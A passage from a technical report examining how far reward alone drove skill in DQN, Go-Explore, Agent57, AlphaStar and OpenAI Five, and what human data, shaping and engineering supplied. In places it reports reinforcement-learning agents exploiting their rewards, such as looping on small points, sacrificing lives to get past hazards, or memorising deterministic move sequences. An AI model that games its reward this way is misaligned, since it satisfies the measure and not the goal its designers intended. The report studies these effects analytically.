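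Whether this counts against the claim that reward produced the skill depends on what kind of help search is. Search has no knowledge built in about where to place a stone, and the same procedure worked on three board games and 57 video games, so it easily passes the rough test of generality. But it does assume a certain sort of problem. Marcus expected the method to work for games with two players, no hidden information and no chance, and to become less effective the further a problem was from these conditions. The method also worked on Atari games, which have only one player. But MuZero's model predicts a single outcome for each action, with no allowance for chance, and its designers note that they did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

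All of these programs relied on human games or search, in addition to reward, to learn which moves to play. AlphaGo's policy network did its reinforcement learning without search, but only after training on 30 million positions from human games. AlphaGo Zero and its successors started from random weights and learned which moves to play entirely from search. The closest examples of learning without either are NeuroGo and RLGO, two older programs mentioned in the AlphaGo Zero paper. Both learned from self-play by adjusting their predictions of game outcomes, and reached only a weak amateur level. But their networks were far simpler, and NeuroGo's designer had built Go concepts into its structure, so nobody can tell from these results how far win-or-loss reward alone would take a modern network.

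## Atari games: learning from pixels and a score

The Atari 2600 was a late-1970s home games console with a joystick and a single button. Its games became a standard test for reinforcement learning after 2013, when researchers introduced the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). This software runs dozens of the games in an emulator and gives a program the screen image and the score. DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network) was the first program to play many of them well with a single method. It did not copy human games or use tree search, so it comes closer than AlphaGo or AlphaZero to learning from reward alone.

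### How DQN learned

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a separate convolutional network on each of 49 games, using the same design and settings every time. The network takes the last few screen images and estimates a value, $Q(s,a)$, for each available action. This is the total discounted reward the program will collect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. The program normally picks the action with the highest estimate. During training it also acts at random, all the time at first and 10% of the time after the first million frames.

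Suppose the program takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and ends up in situation $s'$. If its estimates are right, $Q(s,a)$ should equal $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action in $s'$. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between the two:

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\theta^-$ is an older copy of them, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, set to 0.99. With repeated updates, the value of a reward spreads back to the situations that led to it.

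This method, Q-learning, was more than twenty years old, but it tended to become unstable when combined with a neural network. DeepMind used two remedies. The program stores its last million frames and trains on random samples from them, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from in order. It also computes its targets from the older weights $\theta^-$, which it updates only occasionally, so that the targets don't move with every adjustment. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) write in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when the stored experience was switched off.

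DQN outscored the best earlier learning programs on 43 of the 49 games. DeepMind also compared it with a professional games tester, on a scale where random play counts as 0% and the tester as 100%. DQN scored above 75%, the team's threshold for human-level play, on 29 games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side of the wall and send the ball through to knock out bricks from behind. Nobody had rewarded it for tunnelling, so this is a small example of an ability that arose from pursuing a simple reward.

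### What DeepMind and the game designers supplied

Mnih and colleagues list the prior knowledge they used: the score, the number of actions, the number of lives left, and the fact that the input is an image. The list is fair, but some of these items helped more than the description suggests, and the preprocessing and settings also helped.

The score was probably the most valuable piece of human design. Game designers wrote it to show human players how they were doing, and many games award points early and often. In Breakout every brick earns points, and even a paddle moving at random will sometimes return the ball. These frequent rewards help the learner much as shaping would. DeepMind didn't write them, which counts in DQN's favour. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that an independent party developed the games, which avoids experimenter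 bias. It also warns that in some games a program can get stuck collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring what a person would consider the main goal.

DeepMind did alter the score during training. Because points vary enormously in size between games, the team clipped every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, which let them use the same learning rate for every game. As a result, DQN could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) removed the clipping from Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, and rescaled its targets automatically instead. The score rose from 106,056 to 340,076 on Atlantis and from 98 to 1,172 on Venture, but fell from 31,700 to 8,220 on Battle Zone and from 60,142 to 589 on Star Gunner. So the clipped reward was sometimes much easier to learn from, even though it misstates the goal.

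The life counter changed the goal in a similar way. During training, DQN treated the loss of a life as the end of an attempt, so its estimates of future reward included nothing after a death. It therefore learned to avoid dying even in games that don't deduct points for it. Machado and colleagues recommend ending an attempt only when the game ends, partly because the life counter is game-specific information and partly because other researchers had found that using it can hurt performance.

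Other adjustments dealt with the screen and the controls:

- DQN chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it in between. This let it play about four times as many games for the same computation, and it put fewer decisions between an action and its consequences.
- Some objects on an Atari screen appear only on alternate frames, because the console could draw only a few at once. The team merged neighbouring frames to stop the flickering, removed the colour and shrank the image to 84 by 84 pixels.
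- The network saw four of these images at a time, from which it could work out which way things were moving.
- The program could choose only among the actions valid in each game, from 4 to 18 of them. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) instead made its agent choose among all 18 in every game.

DeepMind chose the learning rate and other settings through an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider). It then kept them fixed, so the other 44 games were a reasonable test of whether the method was general. But Machado and colleagues report that some later researchers chose settings using the whole collection of games, and some tuned them separately for each one.

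People also designed the network's structure. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) tested how much this mattered by turning concepts built into DQN's network into a fixed set of simple visual features. A linear learner, which only has to find a weight for each feature, performed competitively with DQN. In the 2017 tests by Machado and colleagues, a learner of this type and DQN each beat the other on the same number of games. Much of DQN's 2015 performance was therefore possible without learning visual features, provided a person had already designed suitable ones. Later deep networks did better. On Asterix, for example, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports 4,359 points for DQN and 375,080 for a successor.

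### An emulator that always does the same thing

The original console had no source of random numbers and the emulator was deterministic, so the same joystick movements from the same start always produced the same game. A program could therefore get a high score by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen.

Some of Machado's co-authors had built a program to do that, called the Brute. It records every sequence of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, it had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

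To tell memorisation from skill, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. On every frame there is a 25% chance that the emulator ignores the new action and repeats the previous one. They trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without this change:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
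| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed and DQN's barely changed, so DQN had learned to respond to the screen. Still, without sticky actions, the Brute beat DQN on two of the five games while ignoring the screen. DeepMind had tried to discourage memorisation by delaying the start of each test game by a random amount, but Machado and colleagues write that programs like the Brute still do well under this scheme.

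They also point out that the original DQN results came from a single training run per game, and that DeepMind reported scores from the best version of the program found during training. Picking the best of many noisy scores overstates how good a program is. Both problems make individual scores less reliable, but they don't undermine the general result.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge defeated it

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through chambers, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding traps. The first reward is a key in the first room. To get it, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb up a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018) estimate in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps.

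*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports scores of zero on Montezuma's Revenge for DQN and four successors, compared with 4,753 for the human tester. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), games began from positions that people had reached, and DQN scored 50 points against 25 for random play. Running DQN on many machines in parallel did not help much either, with an average of 4.16 points in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

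At one reward per half a million steps, random play would find the key about 100 times in the 50 million steps of DQN's training. So, unlike in the corridor with 20 forks, DQN had some rewards to learn from. Machado and colleagues confirm that it occasionally came across rewards but never learned to get them consistently. Discounting probably made learning harder. DQN made 15 decisions per second and discounted future rewards by 1% per decision, so a reward one minute away counted for about a ten-thousandth of its value.

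Machado and colleagues explain that in Pitfall!, random exploration is more likely to lose points than to gain them, so many simple programs learn to stand still.

### Starting near the goal

Salimans and Chen got past the problem by taking starting positions from one human demonstration. Their program first started just before the end of the recorded game. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score from that point, the starting position moved slightly earlier, and so on back to the beginning. This is the same curriculum that solved the corridor in about 30 tries. The program trained on the game score throughout and never received a reward for copying the human player.

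Salimans and Chen were novices at the game. They recorded the demonstration, about 15 minutes long and worth 71,500 points, with a tool that let them rewind time and correct their mistakes. The trained program scored 74,500. It mostly followed their route but picked up more diamonds, and at one point it used a key that reappears after a while, which they hadn't known about. They compared their result with earlier ones:

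| Method | Human examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses for rarely visited states (two versions) | None | 3,705.5 and 6,600 |
| DQfD | Demonstrations | 4,739.6 |
| Ape-X DQfD | Demonstrations | 29,384 |
| Learning from YouTube videos | Videos of play | 41,098 |
| Restarts moved back from the goal | One demonstration | 74,500 |

The comparison is rough because each team added a different amount of randomness to its program's actions. With sticky actions, Salimans and Chen's program averaged only about 10,000 points. It had learned more than a fixed sequence of actions, but it depended heavily on the game unfolding as it had in training. Salimans and Chen note that sticky actions also lower human players' scores, though by less.

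Salimans and Chen found that the demonstration brought hardly any benefit unless the starting position moved gradually backwards. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, had already started training from positions sampled from human play and improved on earlier learning methods, but they didn't move the starting position in this way. Salimans and Chen's method also required the ability to restore the emulator to any moment, which the programs that imitated demonstrations or videos did not need.

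Even with all this help, the method needed 128 GPUs for two weeks and about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of play at normal speed. Salimans and Chen could do only one full run, so they couldn't measure how reliably the method works. It did much worse on some other games they tried, including Gravitar and Pitfall!.

### Rewarding the program for finding something new

Another way to make up for a sparse score is to reward novelty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes a simple version that uses two extra networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers for the screens the program has visited. Its prediction error is larger on unfamiliar screens, so the program receives that error as a bonus. *HAC Explore* (2021), a later paper, credits the method with state-of-the-art results on Montezuma's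 Revenge and similar games, but adds that nobody had shown it could help explore long distances when actions are continuous, as they are for a robot.

A novelty bonus requires no demonstration and no control over where the game starts. People instead add a second reward. Because this reward isn't potential-based, it may change which policy is best, although it shrinks as screens become familiar. Its designers didn't have to know where the key was, so it comes much closer to passing the rough test of generality than a hand-written bonus for climbing the right ladder would. It does rely on the assumption that seeing new things tends to lead to reward, which suits a game about exploring a temple particularly well.

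*Go-Explore* (2019) describes a more direct approach. The program keeps an archive of interestingly different situations it has reached, returns to a promising one, and explores from there. In the basic version, it returns by restoring a saved state of the emulator instead of replaying the moves that led there. DeepMind had not allowed its human tester to save or reload games. Once the program has found a high-scoring path, a second phase of training makes the solution robust to random disturbances.

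Someone has to decide when two situations are different enough to store separately. Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore compares small, coarse copies of the screen. With domain knowledge, a person tells it which facts matter, such as the room, the explorer's position and the keys collected. *Go-Explore* claims substantially higher scores than a closely related earlier method on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, but it makes that claim for the version without domain knowledge only on Montezuma's Revenge. Scores on that game were in the tens of thousands without domain knowledge, while the version with it beat the human world record of 1.2 million.

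To get there, the team had to fix the environment. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later account of the method, explains that the score overflows above a million, and the ALE recorded this as a reward of minus one million. No earlier program had scored high enough to run into this problem. The paper also describes a version that returns to earlier situations by playing its way back instead of restoring a saved emulator state. Because losing a life costs no points, this version learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or back to the entrance of a room. It then often reached the treasure room on its last life, where a bug in the ALE stopped it from moving on to the next level. The team therefore ended each attempt at the first death.

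DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020) reported the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, including Montezuma's Revenge. The program used novelty bonuses but no demonstrations or restored states. It learned a range of policies that differed in how much they explored and how much weight they gave to later rewards, and a controller chose among them during training. The controller thus automated a choice about exploration and discounting that DQN's designers had made once for all games.

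Agent57 trained on 90 billion frames per game, equivalent to about 47 years of continuous play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it scored only 3,094 points on Alien after 1 billion frames, less than half the human score of 7,128, and 252,890 after 90 billion. The same paper introduced a more efficient successor, MEME, which reached 41,049 on Alien after 200 million frames, about as much play as DQN had. Agent57's training therefore overstates how much experience an agent needs to learn without demonstrations, since better algorithms removed most of that requirement within three years.

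The human benchmark is also lower than it may sound. For Montezuma's Revenge, it is 4,753 points, about 1/250 of the world record. Mnih and colleagues had their tester practice each game for about two hours, so beating the benchmark means beating a capable person who is still fairly new to the game.

### What human players already know

The gap between a person's two hours of practice and DQN's 38 days may reflect what people already know as well as how fast they learn. A person new to Breakout already knows how balls bounce, as Kumaran and Hassabis point out. In Montezuma's Revenge, a person can see that the ladder is for climbing, that the skull is probably dangerous and that the key will open something.

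In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this sort of knowledge helps people. They made versions of a game that hid different visual clues, so that players could no longer rely on what they knew about how things look and behave. Removing some kinds of knowledge raised the time people needed to solve the game from 2 minutes to more than 20. General knowledge, such as the idea that a scene consists of objects and that things that look alike behave alike, was critical.

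A person new to a game therefore starts with much more knowledge than DQN does. In this report's terms, the person has had years of pretraining, and the count of hours played includes neither evolution nor childhood. This weakens the criticism that reinforcement learning is slow, but doesn't eliminate it, because 20 minutes is still a tiny fraction of 38 days. That comparison is limited, though, because the games were different and even the players in the hardest versions still had a good deal of other knowledge. They knew what a video game was and presumably expected it to have a goal.

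The experiment also helps explain why demonstrations are so useful in Montezuma's Revenge. A program that copies a person, or starts from positions a person has reached, gets some of the benefit of the person's knowledge about keys and ladders without having to learn it.

### Playing with a real camera and joystick

An emulator is also easier to learn on than a physical console would be. It waits while the program chooses an action, carries out each action immediately and behaves identically on every computer. Sticky actions, which have a 25% chance of repeating the previous action on each frame, delay a new action by only a third of a frame on average, or about 6 milliseconds.

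*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) removed more of these conveniences. The team, at Keen Technologies, includes the game programmer John Carmack and Richard Sutton, who stated the reward hypothesis. They built a robot that moves an ordinary Atari joystick with three small motors, and pointed a camera at the game screen. The game runs at its normal 60 frames per second whether or not the program has decided what to do. The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after something appears on the screen, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action. This delay is about ten frames of the game and similar to a human reaction time.

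The program used a method related to DQN's, with stored experience and an older copy of the network for its targets. Unlike DQN, it also received a summary of its recent actions. It learned on all six games it played, including Pong and Ms. Pacman, using the same settings for each and runs of about five and a half hours. Learning from pixels and a score evidently doesn't require an emulator that waits for the program, at least in these games. But the team measured average reward over time instead of the usual game scores, so the results don't show how much the delay hurt performance.

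The robot still had help seeing the score. The program got its reward from black-and-white square codes displayed beside the game, which signalled 0, +1 or −1, whereas a person reads the score from the digits on the screen. Four more codes marked the corners of the picture so that software could find it and crop the camera image. The team set the motor positions for all 18 actions by hand. They also replaced plastic gears that wore out, adjusted the motors to move more gently, and added an automatic reflex that briefly cut a motor's power when it drew too much current. After that, the experiments ran for about 145 hours without anyone stepping in.

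Javed and colleagues then moved the trained programs to a second robot and joystick, built to the same design. Performance dropped on all six games. In Pong, the program moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In tests on two games, performance improved again when the team let the program continue learning on the new robot. They expect that a program trained in simulation would face a larger mismatch, but they have not yet tried one on the robot.

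## StarCraft II and Dota 2: human replays and hand-written bonuses

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are competitive video games with professional players. In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, built by OpenAI, beat the world champions at Dota 2. Both games run in real time, show players only part of what is happening on the map, and involve far more decisions than Go. OpenAI Five acted about 20,000 times per game, compared with about 150 moves in Go, so a win or loss at the end gave it very little information about which actions had been good.

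DeepMind's StarCraft II program relied on recordings of human games, and OpenAI's Dota 2 program relied on a list of bonuses that the company's engineers wrote by hand. They used these instead of tree search, which had given AlphaGo Zero a target for every move.

### How AlphaStar used human games

A StarCraft II player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Each player commands one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), with different units and strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that AlphaStar had about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, because an action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. Standard reinforcement learning had made little progress on the full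 game. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research environment, reports that baseline programs could not learn to beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then refined the network on 16,000 winning games by players with ratings above 6,200. After this training, and before receiving any reward, AlphaStar played better than 84% of ranked players, with an average rating of 3,699. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, its average rating was about 6,050, above 99.8% of ranked players. The reward for the match itself was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discounting.

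Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for much of AlphaStar's skill. But unlike AlphaGo's policy network, which also started from human games, AlphaStar kept using human games while it learned from reward. Vinyals and colleagues explain why with an example. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will use aircraft badly when it first builds them and lose more often, so training will discourage it from building them again. It would have to stumble on a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps to discover that aircraft are useful.

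DeepMind kept such strategies in play in three ways:

- A penalty for drifting. Training penalised AlphaStar whenever the probabilities it gave to possible actions differed from those of the human-trained network.
- Strategy summaries. From each human game, the team extracted a summary called $z$. It lists the first 20 units and buildings in order, along with the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared at any time in the game. AlphaStar often received one of these summaries as an extra input.
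- Rewards for following the summary. AlphaStar earned more when its own building order and its own set of units were closer to those in $z$. Each type of extra reward was active 25% of the time.

The version that played people online received no summary and chose its own strategy. Vinyals and colleagues argue that the method would work in other domains, but they acknowledge that deciding what to put in the summary required knowledge of StarCraft.

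### AlphaStar without the human games

The team measured what each use of human data added, in a simplified setting with one map and only Protoss players:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (reinforcement learning from random weights) | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 1,020 |
| Same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
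| Same, with strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0, the game's "very easy" bot 418 and its "elite" bot 603. Without human data, AlphaStar scored below the very easy bot.

The middle rows are more surprising, because reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points to imitation alone, and adding the penalty gained another 380. In the corridor with 20 forks, a weak inclination towards the correct turns was enough for the program to learn the rest from reward. In StarCraft the program needed more than a good start, presumably because it soon stopped trying most of the strategies that people had shown it.

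The team limited these runs to $10^{10}$ steps. AlphaStar's own training processed about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, or roughly $1.9 \times 10^{11}$ over 44 days, which is 19 times as many. So human data was essential in the shorter runs, but a program without it might have got further with more time. The experiment also didn't test whether hand-written bonuses like OpenAI's could have replaced the human games.

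People also helped by giving AlphaStar extra information during training. The network that estimated its chances of winning received the opponent's observations, which the rules hide from a player. In a test against fixed opponents, AlphaStar won 82% of games when trained with this information and 22% without it. AlphaStar used these estimates only in training, so it played its matches without seeing anything hidden. This kind of training requires an environment that can reveal both sides of a game.

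The network's structure mattered too. An imitation-only agent's win rate against the elite bot rose from 0% to 87% as the team added, one by one, components designed for lists of units, maps and complicated actions. Most of these components are general enough to use elsewhere.

### A league of opponents with assigned roles

Self-play is less reliable in StarCraft than in Go. Strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. A program that plays only against its latest version can cycle through these strategies forever, forgetting how to beat old ones as it learns to beat new ones.

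DeepMind responded by building a league of programs with different jobs. It periodically added a frozen copy of each program to the league, which held almost 900 copies by the end.

- Main agents, one for each race, were the programs that DeepMind intended to use. They played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and 50% against past members of the league. The rest were against old opponents they could no longer beat, or against past main exploiters.
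- Main exploiters played only against the main agents and looked for their weaknesses. A main exploiter didn't have to be good against anyone else.
- League exploiters played against the whole league, looking for strategies that none of its members could beat.

To avoid wasting games on opponents it had already mastered, a main agent $A$ met a past player $B$ with a probability proportional to

$$\left(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B]\right)^p$$

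where $p$ controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With $p = 1$, an opponent that $A$ beats half the time comes up five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. An opponent that always loses never comes up.

In the simplified setting, main agents alone reached the same 1,540 points as before. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play scored 1,519 Elo, almost as high as the standard mixture of opponents, but it was much more prone to forgetting. Its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

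The league is a fairly general kind of help, because it has no knowledge of StarCraft built into it and, according to Vinyals and colleagues, could work for any multiplayer game. But it still depended on the human games. Each time a main exploiter added a copy of itself to the league, it restarted from the human-trained network, and league exploiters had a 25% chance of doing the same. The gain from exploiters therefore includes whatever they drew from human play at each restart.

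*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the three roles also made training considerably more expensive.

### Limits on sight and speed

A computer can issue thousands of commands per minute and watch the whole map at once, which would let it win without much strategy. DeepMind therefore restricted AlphaStar, with advice from professional players and Blizzard, the developer of StarCraft II.

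AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map, and it got less information about enemy units outside the camera's view. It could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. In live matches, it also responded to events after a delay of about 110 milliseconds, on top of the wait it set between observations. Dario Wünsch, a professional player and co-author of the paper, judged its control excellent but not superhuman.

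The camera made the game harder. An agent trained only by imitation beat the elite bot 87% of the time with the camera and 96% without it. Halving the number of actions allowed barely changed AlphaStar's Elo rating (1,536 instead of 1,540), and cutting the number to a tenth lowered the rating to 1,145. But removing the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that without a limit the program learned more about controlling individual units and less about varied strategies. If so, a rule that people introduced for fairness also guided the program's learning in a useful way.

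An earlier version had looser action limits and did not use the camera. In December 2018 it won all ten of its games against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, although Wünsch did not play his usual race. A prototype that used the camera then lost a game to Komincz.

DeepMind announced AlphaStar's final results in *AlphaStar* (2019) and described them as achieved "without any game restrictions". This is fair as far as the rules of StarCraft go, but AlphaStar received lists of units and their attributes, whereas a person has to interpret a picture. It also played only on the four current maps it had trained on.

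### OpenAI Five's reward table

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, who becomes more powerful by gaining experience and buying items with gold. Streams of computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march along three lanes between the bases. Towers guard the lanes, and the game ends when one team destroys the other's main building, the ancient.

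OpenAI Five started from random weights and learned by self-play, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the other team abandoned, but leaving those out only lowers it to 99.0%.

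As Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the team wrote the reward at the start of the project, based on its members' familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes later. These were the main terms:

| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower, from the outermost tier to the innermost | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
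| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the ancient from full health to zero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero |
| Gaining 1,000 experience | 2 | The hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Landing the killing blow on a creep | −0.16 | The hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero |

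A kill brings a lot of gold and experience, which the table already rewards, so OpenAI added a penalty for killing to keep the total reward from being too high.

OpenAI adjusted the rewards in the table in three ways. The first was to subtract the opposing heroes' average reward from each hero's own, which made the rewards zero-sum. Otherwise both teams could have earned high rewards by collecting gold without fighting and letting the game drag on.

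The second allowed for heroes getting far stronger as the game goes on, so that they collect more gold, kills and so on later. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the game time in minutes.

The third was a setting called team spirit, written $\tau$, which determined how much the heroes shared their rewards. If a hero's own reward is $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

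$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

At $\tau = 0$ each hero is rewarded only for its own successes, and at $\tau = 1$ the heroes share all rewards equally. Only the team's result matters in the end, but a hero learning to fight gets a clearer signal from its own successes. In tests, $\tau = 0$ worked best at the very beginning, but $\tau = 0.5$ soon overtook it. OpenAI raised $\tau$ gradually during training.

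### Adding up the bonuses

A rough example shows how the reward for winning compares with the other rewards. Suppose a game lasts 30 minutes and, for simplicity, the losers destroy nothing. The winners destroy the three outermost towers at 10 minutes and the three second-tier towers at 20 minutes. At 30 minutes they destroy one lane's third-tier tower and two barracks, then the last two towers and the ancient. The average winner also earns 80 more gold per minute than the average loser.

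| Source of reward | Before time adjustment | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three outermost towers | 6.75 | 4.05 |
| Three second-tier towers | 9.00 | 3.24 |
| Buildings destroyed in the final push | 26.00 | 5.62 |
| Lead in gold | 14.40 | 7.37 |
| All of these | 56.15 | 20.28 |
| Winning | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Even after the adjustment, the bonuses come to about four times the reward for winning, not counting experience, kills, deaths and health. The numbers would vary from game to game, but the reward for winning would usually be less than half of the total.

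Discounting made the win matter even less in the early part of a game. OpenAI expresses its discount as a horizon $H$, so that a reward received after a time $t$ counts for roughly $e^{-t/H}$ of its value. Rerun, a second full training run carried out after the match with OG, started with a horizon of three minutes and ended with six. When training began, the reward of 5 for winning was therefore worth $5e^{-20/3}$, or about 0.006, at the start of a 20-minute game (the second game against OG lasted just under 21). This equals the reward for a single piece of gold. By the end of training, the win was worth about 0.18, or 30 pieces of gold. The original OpenAI Five eventually used a horizon of 14 minutes, which makes the win worth 1.2, or 200 pieces.

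For much of its training, the program had almost no direct incentive to win when it chose its first moves. It learned to play the opening for gold, experience and towers, which usually help a team win. A team must destroy some of the towers before it can attack the ancient. The bonuses worked because people who knew the game had chosen good stand-ins for winning.

### Winning as the only reward

OpenAI ran two experiments without the bonuses. The first, described in OpenAI (2018), used a simpler version of the game with one hero on each side. The program was rewarded only for winning or losing, and it learned about ten times more slowly than it did with bonuses. Its progress levelled off somewhat in the middle of the run, whereas programs trained with bonuses usually improved smoothly. It still reached a semi-professional level, with a TrueSkill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best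 program trained with bonuses.

Berner and colleagues repeated the test on a small scale with full teams. They also extended the horizon from three minutes to an hour, because otherwise the win would have counted for almost nothing until late in the game. This program reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for a scripted bot that could defeat beginners and 254 for the version that beat OG. (The scale may differ from the one in the earlier post.) A gap of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games, so the program was far better than the scripted bot and far worse than the champion version. We can't attribute all of its gap with the champion version to the reward, because the champion version also had vastly more training.

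OpenAI called this success surprising. It is good evidence that the bonuses were not strictly necessary for competent play, and it contrasts strikingly with AlphaStar's rating of 149, which was below that of a very easy bot. But AlphaStar had to learn what to build and in what order. OpenAI only removed the bonuses and changed the horizon, so its Dota program still had hand-written scripts to choose which items to buy, which is probably the closest equivalent to a StarCraft building order.

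### Did the bonuses dictate strategy?

OpenAI justifies the bonuses as a way to help the learner work out which of thousands of actions led to success. On this view, they speed up learning and leave the strategy open. The 2018 post gives some evidence for this, since it describes two tactics that are not in the reward table. The program repeatedly gave up its own safe lane to control the enemy's, a tactic that had become standard among professionals only in the previous few years. It also sacrificed gold in the short term for control of the map.

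Another example is creep blocking, in which a hero stands in front of its own creeps to slow them down, so that the fighting takes place closer to its own tower. In the one-against-one game, OpenAI had taught this skill with a special reward. Later, a team member left a two-against-two program training while on holiday, and came back to find that it had learned creep blocking without such a reward. The program still had other bonuses, so this shows only that a program can learn some skills that nobody has specifically rewarded. Silver and colleagues' reward-is-enough hypothesis predicts this kind of by-product.

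Other evidence suggests that the bonuses did affect how the program played. Berner and colleagues write that the bonuses probably influenced its style. The version they trained on wins alone was weaker at the start of the game but had learned to coordinate fights later on, so the bonuses seem to have taught the opening in particular. At one stage the heroes began staying together in a single lane, which brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources of the other lanes. OpenAI responded with more shaping, the penalty for being in the wrong lane. In a later ablation, this penalty provided little benefit.

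OpenAI modelled its rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, but Berner and colleagues say that this guarantee doesn't apply to OpenAI's rewards. For example, potential-based shaping would take back the bonus for having gold when the hero spent or lost the gold, but OpenAI's program kept the bonus.

An accidental discovery during the project more directly shows the gap between earning bonuses and winning. While fixing a bug, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unmodified version. Its total reward hardly changed, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had failed to find this improvement.

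The bonuses left a lot of room for strategy, but they also influenced which strategies the program learned, so the claim that they only sped up learning is too strong.

### Scripts, restrictions and ten months of changes

OpenAI also made some parts of the game easier or took them out of the program's hands. Hand-written rules controlled four things to the end:

- which of its abilities a hero improved as it gained levels
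- which items it bought
- which items it kept ready for use
- the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop

Berner and colleagues think the program could eventually have played better without these scripts, but say they left them in because it was already superhuman. When they first replaced one of the scripts by letting the program decide whether to pay to bring a dead hero back to life, it chose so badly that its whole strategy began to adapt to the mistakes. They fixed this by letting the program make the choice in a gradually increasing share of games.

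The program could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the team removed items that let a player control several units at once. In a short test with 80 heroes, early training was about 20% slower, so the limit on heroes may not have made much difference, but nobody continued that test to professional level.

OpenAI randomly varied the heroes' starting gold, level, speed and other properties in training games, as well as the teams and the items they bought. It began doing this in 2017, after an early one-against-one program beat other bots but faltered against people. With randomised games, the program started to beat people too. The team also varied the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that gives a valuable reward to whoever kills it. At full strength, Roshan always defeated the untrained heroes, who would have learned to avoid it permanently. Making it weak enough to kill in some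 games amounts to a curriculum.

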